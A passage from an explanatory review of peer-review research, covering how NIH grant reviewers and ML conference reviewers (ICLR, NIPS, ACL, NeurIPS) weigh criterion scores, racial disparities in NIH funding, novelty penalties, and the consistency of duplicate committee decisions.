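A second model used the criterion scores to predict which applications NIH funded, and it included applications that panels had not discussed. An approach score one point better multiplied the odds of funding by 6.2, compared with 2.1 for significance and 1.5 for innovation. That one-point improvement in approach would raise a 20% chance of funding to about 61%. The model was right for 89.3% of applications, although predicting rejection every time would have been right for about 81%.

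### What blurs the weights

Applications that score well on one criterion tend to score well on the others. The correlations between criteria ranged from 0.55 to 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, which makes it hard to separate their effects with regression. The environment score has a correlation of 0.44 with the impact score, but its coefficient is slightly negative once the other scores are in the model. This is probably because the environment score adds almost nothing to what the other four already predict, rather than because reviewers penalize applicants for having good laboratories.

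This may also explain why Lindner and colleagues (2015), in *NIH Peer Review: Scored Review Criteria and Overall Impact*, concluded that all five criteria were important contributors. The criterion scores in their study explained a similar share of the variation, 77.7%. A criterion can be closely related to the verdict and still have little separate influence in a regression.

Eblen and colleagues had enough applications to estimate the coefficients precisely even though the five scores were correlated. But a large sample does not explain the correlation. Good applicants may be good at everything, or a halo effect may have influenced all five scores.

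Scores also vary more on some criteria than on others. Investigator and environment scores had a median of 2.0, and the middle half of applications fell within a single point. Approach scores had a median of 4.3 and twice that spread. A criterion cannot separate applications if nearly all of them do well on it, however much reviewers care about it. For example, a reviewer might be ready to reject any unqualified team but never receive an application from one. Because its scores vary more, approach influences the results even more than its weight per point suggests. If we multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its scores across all applications, a typical difference in approach is worth about 10.6 points, compared with 4.1 for significance and 1.5 for innovation.

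Another problem with averaging is that Eblen and colleagues were comparing scores from different groups of people. Only the assigned reviewers, usually three, score the criteria, while the whole panel scores the application. The unexplained quarter of the variation may come from differences in how reviewers combine scores, from the discussion, or from members who never scored the criteria.

The model of impact scores also left out the 52,056 applications that panels did not discuss. These had worse average scores on every criterion, and leaving out the weakest applications can distort the weights. The order of the criteria by weight is probably still right, since Eblen and colleagues found the same order when they predicted which applications panels would discuss.

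A single set of weights can also hide variation between applications. Hug (2023), in *How do referees integrate evaluation criteria into their overall judgment?*, distinguishes a uniform style, in which reviewers apply the same few criteria with the same weights, from a case-by-case style, in which they use many criteria and weigh them afresh for each proposal. NIH's instructions called for the case-by-case style. If reviewers followed them, the 7.6 is an average over applications where approach mattered a great deal and others where it mattered little. Fixed weights fit well, so very large swings in the weights are unlikely, but averaging over several reviewers would smooth out many smaller ones.

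### A career award with other criteria

The research plan also carries the most weight in a programme for career development. The K99/R00 award helps postdoctoral researchers start independent careers, and its overall impact score is supposed to reflect how likely the award is to improve a candidate's chances of doing so. In *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)*, Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues (2024) compared the criterion scores with the impact scores of discussed applications from 2010 to 2017.

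| Criterion | Correlation with impact score | Variation explained by this criterion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Research plan | 0.78 | 62% |
| Candidate | 0.65 | 42% |
| Career development plan | 0.63 | 40% |
| Mentors | 0.55 | 31% |
| Environment | 0.49 | 24% |

The percentages add up to 199% because the criteria overlap, so they are not shares of the verdict and we can't compare them with Eblen and colleagues' coefficients. Scores for the research plan and the career development plan varied by the same amount, with the middle half of applications covering 1.7 points on each. By these percentages, though, the research plan predicted the verdict much better, so spread alone can't explain the difference.

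Schmidt and colleagues also found that applications with an average research plan score between 1 and 2 all had impact scores good enough for funding, whatever their other scores. This was not true of any other criterion. For example, some applications with a perfect average of 1 for the candidate still received impact scores outside the fundable range.

### Individual reviewers and the racial funding gap

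To find out how reviewers combine criterion scores, researchers need each reviewer's scores and overall verdict. In *NIH peer review*, Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020) used such data to test for a harmful kind of commensuration bias, in which reviewers give Black and white applicants the same criterion scores but count weaknesses more heavily against Black applicants. This bias might have contributed to the funding gap between 2014 and 2016, when NIH funded 10.2% of R01 applications from Black researchers and 18.5% of those from white researchers. Lee, whose work on commensuration had suggested the hypothesis, was a coauthor.

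The team used the scores that assigned reviewers gave before any discussion. They matched 890 applications from Black researchers with 1,676 from white researchers on eight characteristics, including career stage, field, type of degree and the institution's level of NIH funding. This gave them 7,471 reviews.

Erosheva and colleagues found that overall scores were 0.466 points worse for Black applicants on the 1 to 9 scale, after adjusting for the panel, the reviewer and the part of NIH involved. When they also adjusted for characteristics of the applicant and application, the gap was 0.350 points. A gap that size matters because a change of 0.3 points could move an application from the 15th percentile to the 20th, at a time when NIH typically funded between 10% and 20% of applications. Once they adjusted for the criterion scores as well, the gap shrank to 0.014 points, which is statistically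 indistinguishable from zero.

The weight of the approach score did differ between white and Black applicants. A one-point worse approach score worsened the overall score by 0.598 points for white applicants and 0.639 for Black applicants. Differences in the other weights partly cancelled this out, and the combined effect on an overall score rarely reached 0.1 points.

The gap was already present in the criterion scores. Approach, the criterion with the most weight, averaged 4.75 for Black applicants and 4.12 for a random sample of white applicants. The criterion scores carried this disparity into the verdict, although psychologists had suggested that explicit criteria reduce bias by directing attention to merit. The data do not show why the criterion scores differed. Erosheva and colleagues list several possibilities, including reviewers' racial preferences, differences in research topic,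 and disadvantages that build up over a career. They also don't assume that reviewers score the criteria first. If some reviewers chose a verdict and then fitted the criterion scores to it, any bias in the verdict would also appear in the criterion scores, and the test would not detect it.

The same data provide a check on the earlier weights. The table shows both sets of weights on the reviewers' 1-to-9 scale, with Eblen and colleagues' coefficients divided by ten.

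| Criterion | Eblen and colleagues (2010–2013) | Erosheva and colleagues (2014–2016, white applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Significance | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Innovation | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Investigators | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Environment | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Erosheva and colleagues found the same order when they used individual scores and included applications that panels never discussed. Neither averaging scores nor leaving out undiscussed applications therefore explains why the approach criterion has the most weight.

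Their results also give a rough idea of how much disagreement arises when reviewers combine scores. Before adjustment for criterion scores, the verdicts had a standard deviation of 0.500 between reviewers and another of 1.284 that the model could not explain. After adjustment, these fell to 0.286 and 0.562. Squaring and adding each pair shows that the total variance fell from about 1.90 to 0.40, so about a fifth of the variation remains after every reviewer's scores go through the same weighted sum. Differences in how reviewers combine scores are only one part of that fifth, which also includes rounding to whole numbers and any quality that the five criteria miss. The other four fifths may overstate how much reviewers disagree about the work, since a halo effect would also tie criterion scores closely to verdicts.

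Scores recorded after a panel discussion are less reliable for estimating how much weight each criterion carries. NIH asks reviewers who change their overall score to update their criterion scores too, but Erosheva and colleagues found that only 43% of them did.

### Who gets a discussion

For many applications, the preliminary verdict is decisive, because panels discuss only those with the better scores. Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026) studied this stage in *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals*, using a public version of the 2014–2016 data. Panels discussed 56.4% of applications from white researchers and 43.9% of those from Black researchers.

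A causal decomposition estimates how much of a gap would remain if one of its possible causes were the same for both groups. Prakash and colleagues hypothetically gave Black applicants preliminary overall scores with the same distribution as those of white applicants in the same part of the review system. They kept each panel's discussion rate fixed, because moving one application into discussion displaces another. The estimated gap fell to 0.1 percentage points, with a plausible range from −2.7 to 2.9. Equalising career stage, degree and institutional funding together made little difference, as did equalising the field and the part of NIH that handled the application.

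The result depends on the assumption that no unmeasured factor, such as an aspect of quality that the scores miss, affects both the scores and the choice of applications to discuss. It is also not very surprising, since panels choose mainly by the preliminary scores, although any member can have a low-scoring application discussed. Together with the earlier study, it suggests that reforms should address the causes of the differences in criterion scores, not how reviewers combine the scores. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much the applicant's perceived race contributes to these differences. Prakash and colleagues cite one in which removing identifying details such as names halved the gap in overall scores, and another in which changing the names on otherwise identical applications made little or no difference.

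### Do reviewers penalise novelty?

In both sets of NIH data, applications with better innovation scores received slightly better verdicts when their other scores were equal. The weight on innovation is low, but if reviewers penalized novelty itself when combining scores into a verdict, we would expect the coefficient to have the opposite sign.

Reviewers could still penalize novelty through the other scores, such as approach, where Lee suspected that novel proposals lose points. With Eblen and colleagues' coefficients, a one-point improvement in the innovation score improves the impact score by 1.4 points, but a 0.2-point decline in the approach score worsens it by 1.5 points, more than offsetting the gain. Novelty can also help by making a project look more significant. The innovation coefficient leaves out both indirect effects.

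Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* by measuring novelty without asking the reviewers. In a real grant competition at a leading US university, they randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 reviewers, producing 2,130 evaluations. They counted a proposal as more novel if more of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in earlier research. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise.

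This is better evidence of a penalty than the NIH coefficient, because random assignment means that the most novel proposals did not simply go to the harshest reviewers. But the researchers could not randomise novelty, so those proposals may have been weaker in other ways. An unusual pair of keywords can also indicate confusion as well as originality, and the experiment took place at only one institution. It supports Lee's concern about conservatism but does not show whether reviewers marked novel work down on particular criteria or gave those criteria the wrong weight.

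### NIH tries to change the weights

NIH changed its form for applications due on or after 25 January 2025. *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (Reed, 2026) lists among the reasons too much emphasis on approach, too little attention to significance and innovation, and the undue influence of reputation. Reed was acting director of the NIH centre that runs peer review.

NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* keeps the five criteria, which regulations require, but groups them into three factors:

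- Factor 1, importance of the research, combines significance and innovation in a single score from 1 to 9.
- Factor 2, rigour and feasibility, covers approach and also has a score from 1 to 9.
- Factor 3, expertise and resources, covers investigators and environment. Reviewers judge only whether these are sufficient for the project, and have to explain any gaps.

Reviewers are not allowed to comment on expertise and resources they judge sufficient, so they cannot add praise for a famous laboratory. The earlier scores suggest that this change loses little information, since most applicants did well on both criteria. It may also do little for racial equality. Prakash and colleagues converted the old investigator and environment scores into judgements of sufficient or insufficient, using various cut-offs, and estimated which applications would then have reached discussion. The racial gap barely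 changed under plausible cut-offs. However, they had no data from the new form and could not model the merger of significance and innovation.

The larger change is in how reviewers should reach a verdict. In training slides for reviewers, NIH (2025) argues that a strong approach cannot give a project of limited importance more impact. The Factor 1 score should therefore limit how good the overall score can be, and the other factors can only confirm that score or make it worse. NIH's January 2026 *Reviewer Guide* calls Factor 1 "the primary driver of overall impact". Reed describes this as NIH's first explicit guidance on weighting.

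In effect, NIH has added a floor rule for importance but not for rigour. If one project scores 5 for importance and 2 for rigour, and another has those scores reversed, the first would have come out about 0.6 points ahead under the old form, assuming Erosheva and colleagues' weights and the same score for significance and innovation. Under the new guidance, the first project's overall score can't be better than 5, while the second's could be 2 or worse. Reviewers still decide how far rigour should pull down the second project's verdict, and the guide asks them to explain when they weigh the factors differently from their colleagues.

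Reed reports a first analysis of 31,432 observations from the first round under the new form. The coefficients for the overall score were 0.47 for Factor 1, 0.54 for Factor 2 and 0.11 for Factor 3. The accompanying text swaps the labels of the first two factors, but their coefficients are close. Reed compares the new figures with Eblen and colleagues' 7.6 for approach and 3.4 for significance, and concludes that importance now carries more weight.

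That comparison probably overstates the change. Factor 1 combines two of the old criteria, so its weight should be compared with their sum. In Erosheva and colleagues' data, approach had a weight of 0.598 and significance and innovation together had 0.387, a ratio of about 1.5. The new ratio is about 1.15. This is still a move in the direction NIH wanted, but some of it could come from the new form. Reviewers now give one score for importance instead of two, and the framework also covers many kinds of grant besides the R01. Reviewers who know that importance limits the verdict may also adjust the importance score to suit the verdict they want.

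The coefficients can't show whether reviewers obey the limit. If every reviewer took the worse of the two scores as the verdict, they would all be obeying it. But if rigour usually received the worse score, as approach did on the old form, rigour would usually decide the verdict and could easily have the larger coefficient. Counting the reviews in which the overall score is better than the Factor 1 score would be a more direct test, but Reed does not report that number.

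On the new form, reviewers decide privately how much innovation adds to importance, so later studies will not be able to estimate a separate weight for innovation from the scores.

### Hiding the overall score

Fewer applications now receive final scores, too. After a 43-day government shutdown in 2025 disrupted reviewing, NIH reduced the share of applications discussed from about half to about a third. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* labels the middle third "competitive but not discussed" and still allows them to be funded. In the years that Eblen and colleagues studied, only one undiscussed application was funded.

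A further proposal would restrict who sees the final scores that remain. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), released on 14 August, would have NIH report the top 25% of applications as "most competitive", those from 26% to 50% as "competitive", and the rest as "not discussed". Panel members would still give overall scores, and NIH would average them to assign the category. But it would not release the average or the percentile to applicants, programme staff, NIH leaders or the advisory councils. They would all still receive the written critiques and the criterion or factor scores. Public comment closed on 13 October 2026.

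NIH argues that scores are estimates that distinguish imperfectly between applications, and that officials should also consider health priorities, budgets and the rest of their portfolio. That is a reasonable objection to funding strictly by small differences in score. Under the proposal, though, an official choosing between two "most competitive" applications would have the assigned reviewers' factor scores but not the panel's overall verdict. Officials who wanted a finer ranking would have to combine the factor scores themselves, and the notice does not specify how. Some of the combining would therefore move from the panel, which records its verdict as a number, to officials, who may not record theirs that way.

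### Weights fixed by formula

The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which fund researchers' training and careers, use a fixed formula to calculate the total score. For their postdoctoral fellowships, experts score each proposal from 0 to 5 on excellence, impact, and quality of implementation. These scores count for 50%, 30% and 20% of the total, and proposals below 70% cannot receive funding. A proposal with scores of 5, 4 and 4 gets 90%, as does one with 4, 5 and 5, because a point of excellence adds as much to the total as a point on both of the other criteria.

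Such a formula rules out disagreements like the one between the *LaVCa* reviewers, and applicants know in advance how much a gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another. But a criterion's effect on the ranking depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its published weight. If nearly every proposal scored 4.5 for implementation, that criterion would hardly affect the order despite its 20% weight, for the same reason that environment hardly mattered at NIH.

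Experts also have to do some of the weighing themselves, because the Excellence score covers both how ambitious the research is and how sound its methods are. Before giving that score, each expert has to decide how much strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. An expert who dislikes the calculated total can also change a criterion score until the formula gives one they prefer. Fixed weights ensure that scores are always added up in the same way, but experts may still choose those scores with a total in mind.

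## What conference records show about the weight of each criterion

Many of the weights estimated from NIH records relate some people's criterion scores to other people's final scores. Conference records don't have this problem, because each ICLR review contains one person's criterion scores and overall rating. Kitch and Shah could therefore estimate the community mapping for 2026 from individual reviews.

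### Fitting a mapping without assuming its shape

Their method starts from isotonic regression, which picks the monotone mapping with the smallest squared errors. Suppose 100 reviews with scores of 3, 3 and 2 have an average rating of 5.0, and 100 reviews with scores of 3, 3 and 3 have an average of 4.6. The higher third score seems to have lowered the rating, which can't happen in a monotone mapping, so isotonic regression gives both combinations the pooled average of 4.8. Where the averages already rise with the scores, it doesn't change them.

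To limit overfitting, Kitch and Shah add a penalty for straying from a weighted sum. They look for the monotone mapping *f* and the weighted sum *g* (with a constant) that together minimise

(1/*N*) Σⱼ (*f*(*x*ⱼ) − *y*ⱼ)² + (*λ*/*K*) Σₓ (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))².

The first part measures how badly *f* fits the *N* ratings. The second measures how far *f* is from *g*, averaged over the *K* combinations of scores that occur in the data. There is no penalty if *λ* is 0, and *f* has to be a weighted sum if *λ* is infinite. Kitch and Shah try 20 values of *λ* on three quarters of the reviews, keep the one that best predicts the ratings in the remaining quarter, and then refit the mapping to all the reviews.

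In simulations where the overall score was a weighted sum of the criterion scores, this method did about as well as ordinary linear regression. When the simulated reviewers judged by the lowest weighted score instead, linear regression's error was about 1.2 times as large as this method's with 50 reviews and more than 13 times as large with 1,000. More data did not help linear regression much, because a weighted sum cannot reproduce a rule based on the lowest score.

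A weighted sum can make equally important criteria look unequal, as in the earlier example of feasibility and novelty. It can also give the less important criterion the larger weight. Suppose the reviewer in that example gives 0.2 instead of 0 to a proposal that is only feasible, so that feasibility matters more to her than novelty. If she reads one proposal with both qualities, ten that are only feasible and one that is only novel, the best-fitting weights (again without a constant) are 0.24 for feasibility and 0.38 for novelty. Adding a constant corrects the order in this example, but not in every such case.

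Kitch and Shah raise this problem about a 2023 study by Lane and colleagues, in which evaluators scored designs for a NASA robot's arm. Lane and colleagues concluded that experts in only one of the two relevant fields gave novelty more weight than experts in both did. Kitch and Shah say that evaluators with the opposite priorities could have produced the same regression results, though they don't show that this happened.

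### What moves an ICLR rating

Isotonic regression produces a table of ratings, not weights, so Kitch and Shah measured each criterion's importance by how much it helps to predict the rating. They added the three criteria to the prediction one at a time, in every possible order, and averaged the improvement from each to get its Shapley value. Contribution accounted for 47% of the criteria's combined predictive power, compared with 33% if the shares had been equal. Soundness came second and presentation last. The results for 2025 were similar.

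The 47% comes from Shapley values and is not a weight like the NIH coefficients. A criterion can have a high Shapley value because reviewers care about it, because its scores vary a lot, or because it combines many qualities. The last reason probably matters here. Na and Kim (2026) point out in *ReviewMap* that ICLR's contribution criterion can combine novelty, value and significance for the venue, whereas some other conferences score soundness, significance or excitement separately. A score that broad is already close to an overall verdict, so it would predict the rating well even if reviewers gave each of those qualities only modest weight.

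How much an extra point adds to the overall rating also depends on the paper's other scores. In the community mapping, one more point on a criterion adds about 0.4 to the rating when the other scores are 1s and 2s, and about 1.2 when they are 3s and 4s. A weighted sum would add the same amount in both cases. In the NIH data, better approach scores also helped more when significance was high, but the difference was much smaller.

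Hotel ratings follow a different pattern. Kitch and Shah also fitted a mapping to 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel ratings from 2019. With every other score at three stars, raising service from one star to two made a large difference to the overall rating, while raising it from four to five made almost none. One bad aspect can spoil a hotel stay, whereas a selective conference may have more reason to reward papers that are strong all round.

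The ICLR pattern could also come from the rating scale. Reviewers may add up the criterion scores and translate the total into one of the six permitted ratings. If each low rating covers a wider range of totals than each high rating, an extra point will raise a weak paper's rating less than a strong paper's, even though the criteria don't interact. Such a translation would leave each reviewer's ranking of papers almost unchanged. Kitch and Shah compared their mapping with a plain weighted sum, which doesn't allow for this uneven translation.

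There is good evidence that the ICLR mapping is not exactly a weighted sum. Of all the values of *λ*, zero predicted the held-out ratings best and infinity worst. But the departure from a weighted sum could still be small, because ICLR's form allows only 64 combinations of scores, and an average of nearly 1,200 reviews for each is enough to detect even a slight departure.

Data from earlier years suggest that the departure from linearity is small in practice. Compared with linear regression, the method reduced prediction error by 1.8% for 2023, 4.5% for 2024 and 1.8% for 2025, and none of these gains was statistically significant. In a second set of 2024 reviews, which Kitch and Shah used to compare people with AI reviewers, the human reviewers' mapping looked close to linear. A weighted sum therefore seems adequate for predicting ratings, though it may mislead someone who wants to know how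 much an improvement would raise a particular paper's rating.

Most of the prediction error arose because reviewers who gave the same criterion scores gave different overall ratings. For 2025 the mean squared error was 1.26, so predictions typically missed by about 1.1 points. Kitch and Shah estimate that a better mapping could have removed only about 0.01 of the 1.26.

### How far reviews stray from the community mapping

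For 2026, Kitch and Shah measured this variation as each review's distance from the community mapping, which is commensuration bias in their narrow sense. The median distance was about 0.8 points on the 0-to-10 scale and the mean was 0.9, a little under half of the 2-point gap between neighbouring ratings. About 1% of reviews (some 760) were more than 3 points away, and 0.1% were more than 4 points away.

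Part of this distance comes from rounding. Reviewers can only give even numbers, so if the mapping gives 5, the closest ratings are 4 and 6, each a point away. If the mapping's values were spread evenly between the permitted ratings, a reviewer who followed it perfectly and rounded to the nearest rating would still be 0.5 points away on average. The reviews furthest from the mapping are more informative, because rounding to the nearest rating explains at most 1 point of the distance.

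Reviewers with similar expertise may combine scores in more similar ways. In the robot study, the held-out prediction error was 0.53 for evaluators with expertise in both fields and 0.89 for all evaluators together. The first figure is very imprecise, however, because it comes from only 89 evaluations.

To estimate the effect on decisions, Kitch and Shah imagined a conference that accepts the 29% of papers with the highest average ratings, matching ICLR's acceptance rate among papers that received a decision. They then replaced every rating with the one the community mapping gives and selected papers again. This changed the decision for nearly 16% of papers.

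Both lists are the same length, so about 8% of papers lose their places and another 8% gain one. The papers that lose their places make up about 28% of those accepted. If the two lists were unrelated, about 41% of decisions would differ. By comparison, the selection by Noothigattu and colleagues replaced about 21% of the papers that IJCAI accepted.

Small changes have large effects in such a system because so many papers are near the cut-off. Kitch and Shah calculate that if one randomly chosen reviewer of each paper moved their rating by one level, about 30% of decisions would flip. Some of the 16% of decisions that changed may also be tie-breaks. The average of four ratings moves in steps of half a point, so many papers share the same average, and the finer ratings from the mapping put them in order.

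Some of what this procedure removes is also probably not bias, since an overall rating may reflect a merit or flaw that the coarse criterion scores miss. If so, two reviewers of the same paper should tend to depart from the mapping in the same direction, a pattern that personal habits of weighing the criteria should not produce on their own.

Real conferences don't apply a cut-off either. At ICLR, area chairs make the decisions after reading the reviews. In *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*, Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023) modelled decisions at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. They used reviewers' average scores, the recommendations of area chairs and those of the senior area chairs above them. The chairs' recommendations predicted the decisions far better than the scores did.

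Reviewers' scores still matter, because chairs see them before making a recommendation, but the chairs' role means the 16% could be too high or too low. A chair may reduce the effect of commensuration bias by discounting a rating that doesn't match its criterion scores, or may add more bias by combining the evidence in an unusual way.

### Two forms without an overall score

Some organisers have tried to deal with the problem by removing the overall score. In 2016 the conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS) replaced its single score from 1 to 10 with separate scores from 1 to 5 for technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) explains that area chairs had previously been combining reviewers' decisions. The organisers wanted reviewers to evaluate the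 papers and chairs to make the decisions. They also hoped that separate scores would focus discussion on facts more than opinions.

The new form moved the job of combining criteria from reviewers to chairs, but didn't make it easier. The organisers had told reviewers to give a 3 or higher only to the top 30% of submissions, yet nearly 60% of scores were that high, and the conference could accept only 23% of papers. On each criterion, when the same reviewer had read two papers, they gave both the same score more than 30% of the time.

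After the reviews were in, the organisers asked reviewers to rank the papers they had read, and 2,189 did so. The rankings played no part in the decisions, but they show which papers reviewers preferred overall. Shah and colleagues compared pairs of papers by the median of the four scores a reviewer gave each one, and the result agreed with that reviewer's ranking about 90% of the time. A rule that treats all four criteria alike could therefore reproduce most preferences. This would be expected if papers that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others, because the exact weights would then matter mainly for papers with mixed scores.

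The rankings also mostly fit the assumption behind isotonic regression. Shah and colleagues found only 55 pairs of papers in which a reviewer scored one paper higher on all four criteria but ranked it lower. These pairs came from 44 reviewers, a small share of the total.

Reviewers were less consistent about fatal flaws, which they could flag separately from the four scores. In 349 pairs, a reviewer ranked a paper with a flagged flaw above one without. Shah and colleagues suggest that either these reviewers had done a poor job or the criteria were "grossly inadequate" for expressing their opinions. Some of these rankings can be reasonable, since a reviewer who wants to reject both papers can prefer an interesting paper with a fatal flaw to a dull one without. This explanation is less convincing for the 55 pairs in which both papers were either accepted or among the best-scoring rejected ones.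 If a fatal flaw worked as a floor rule, a flawed paper should not rank above a serious candidate for acceptance.

Shah and colleagues recommended that future conferences keep the separate scores and have reviewers give an overall verdict again, as a ranking without ties.

ACL 2023 also replaced its overall recommendation, but with only two scores, soundness (five levels) and excitement (nine levels). The organisers wanted to accept any sound paper at least to *Findings*, a companion publication, and to keep the limited places at the main conference for the most exciting work. They also wanted the two scores to help authors. They explained that an author who gets 2 for soundness and 4 for excitement knows that the paper needs revision, while one who gets 4 for soundness and 2 for excitement was merely unlucky not to get a reviewer with similar interests.

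ACL's form tied each score to a different decision, so reviewers did not have to weigh excitement against soundness. Chairs still had to use judgement, and excitement was not a strict requirement for the main conference, where 39% of accepted papers had a negative excitement score from at least one reviewer. Rogers and colleagues write that the two scores were partly intended to make it harder for chairs to sort papers by score.

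The organisers had also hoped that soundness scores would be less noisy than excitement scores, because soundness is the more specific question. Soundness did no better on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. Across all papers, alpha was 0.22 for soundness and 0.23 for excitement. Soundness did do better on uncorrected agreement. When Rogers and colleagues reduced both scores to positive or negative, reviewers agreed on soundness for 54% of papers and on excitement for 44%. The gap was wider for accepted papers, at 77% and 37%. Rogers and colleagues read this as a sign that specific questions help, but if almost everyone calls accepted papers sound, reviewers will often agree by chance.

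### Verdict first or criteria first

All these analyses treat the criterion scores as the input, but some reviewers may choose a verdict first and fit the scores to it. A review with three 3s and a 6 would have the same numbers either way, so regression cannot show which came first, however many reviews are included.

If reviewers score the criteria first, the 47% for contribution shows roughly how much contribution drives their verdicts. If they choose the verdict first, it may only show that contribution is where they record a general liking for a paper, perhaps because a contribution score is harder to dispute than a soundness score. The measure of commensuration bias has the same weakness. A reviewer who dislikes a paper for a bad reason and lowers every score to match will be close to the community mapping and look unbiased. The reviewers furthest from the mapping may instead be those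 who scored each criterion honestly and then gave a verdict that didn't follow from the scores.

Conference records contain only indirect signs of a halo effect. Na and Kim had three AI models label 17,654 comments from reviews of 500 ICLR 2026 papers. In 17% of the reviews, the models found no comment that judged the paper's novelty, significance or fit with the venue. Those reviewers still had to score the paper's contribution, which was the best predictor of their overall rating. Some may have based that score on a general impression, or they may have had reasons they didn't write down. In a test, the models found more such judgements than human annotators did, so the true share of reviews without one could be higher.

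Reviewers at ACL agreed about as much on excitement as on soundness, which may be another sign that their enthusiasm affects both scores. One would expect them to agree more about whether the evidence supports a claim than about whether the claim is exciting, and the difference would shrink if enthusiasm affected both scores. But it would also shrink if soundness is hard to judge, or if reviewers disagree about what it requires.

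The wording of some forms encourages reviewers to decide whether to accept a paper before they score the criteria. At NIPS in 2016, a 3 on any criterion meant "poster level", the standard for acceptance, and a 4 meant good enough for a talk. Reviewers therefore had to consider whether a paper should be accepted to score its clarity. The *ACL’23 Peer Review Form* defined soundness in terms of whether any of the conference's venues should accept the paper, although its instructions were to ignore novelty and excitement. In surveys after the conference, some respondents complained that the new scores resembled the old overall recommendation.

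Removing the overall score also does not show whether reviewers decide on a verdict before or after scoring the criteria. NIPS reviewers in 2016 could not enter a verdict before the criterion scores, but they could still have had one in mind. The close match between those scores and their later rankings could arise either way. To find out which comes first, organisers would have to run an experiment, such as changing only the quality of a paper's prose and checking whether its soundness score changes too.

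### Novelty at journals and funders

Researchers can get around the halo effect by measuring novelty without asking reviewers. Boudreau and colleagues did this with grant proposals and found that those with unusual pairs of keywords got lower scores. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, applied a similar idea to 27,323 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals, and found that more novel manuscripts did better in review.

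They looked at which pairs of journals each manuscript cites, and compared how often papers cite each pair together with how often they would if citations were shuffled at random. A manuscript counts as novel if its most unusual pairs are very rare, and as conventional if its typical pairs are common. It can be both, for instance if most of its references are standard for its field but a few are unexpected.

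Journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, after adjustment for conventionality and other manuscript features. The average acceptance rate was 32%. The advantage for conventionality was larger, at 19.9 points, though at *Cell* it counted against a manuscript. In general, the journals favoured work that added something unusual to familiar material.

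Most of the preference for novelty came from editors, who sent the most novel fifth of manuscripts to reviewers 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Across the journals with data on recommendations, reviewers showed no strong preference either way, although those at the physics journals were somewhat more positive about novel work. Among manuscripts with equally favourable reviews, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7.0 points more often than the least novel fifth, and 18.1 points more often at *Cell*. Teplitskiy and colleagues found no sign that reviewers disagreed more about novel manuscripts.

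Missing data weaken these results. The researchers calculated novelty from the published version of each paper, so they had to leave out rejected manuscripts that they couldn't trace to another journal, which made up nearly half of all rejections at *Cell*. If the most novel rejected papers were also the least likely to be published elsewhere, the advantage of novelty would look larger than it is. Papers can also change between submission and publication, but for 2,778 *Cell* submissions with both versions available, the two novelty scores had a correlation of 0.75, and novelty at submission also predicted acceptance. Unusual references, like unusual keywords, are only a rough sign of a new idea.

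If both findings are right, the difference may be due to what reviewers can see. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which evaluators are unbiased and value ideas that change their minds. An idea can only do that if they doubted it beforehand. Results in a finished paper can overcome that doubt, but a grant proposal has no results yet, so the same evaluators may reject a surprising proposal and later welcome the completed study. Novel proposals may also be weaker on average, in which case funders who reject them could be responding to quality.

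Institutional roles may also matter. Journal editors choose freely among well-reviewed papers and have an interest in publishing work that attracts attention. Programme officers at the National Science Foundation can fund very novel projects despite lower verdicts from reviewers, but they make little use of this power.

Approach had the most weight at NIH while contribution has the most at ICLR, perhaps also because NIH reviewers judge proposals and ICLR reviewers judge finished papers. In a proposal, the methods are the main evidence that the project will succeed, but a finished paper can show what it achieved. But the two review forms also split quality into different criteria, and a grant reviewer who had to give a single score for "contribution" might rely on it as much as ICLR reviewers do.

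## What happens when different reviewers judge the same work

Each paper or grant application usually goes to one small group of reviewers, so we can't tell from the records what another group would have decided. A few conference organisers and researchers have had separate groups judge the same work. Their results show how much a verdict depends on who the reviewers are, and some help explain why.

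### Two committees for the same paper

As chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two committees with different reviewers and area chairs. They describe the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated it on a larger scale, with committees that did not know any paper had a duplicate. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

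| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee did not share | 49.4% | 50.6% |

In both years the two committees agreed on about three quarters of the papers, but each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Overall agreement was higher because each committee rejected about three quarters of submissions, so they often rejected the same ones. Chance alone would have produced about one and a half times as many split decisions.

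Many of the split decisions were about borderline papers. In 2021 area chairs could mark a decision as one they would be willing to change. If splits involving these decisions count as agreement, the share of split decisions falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. After NeurIPS announced its decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

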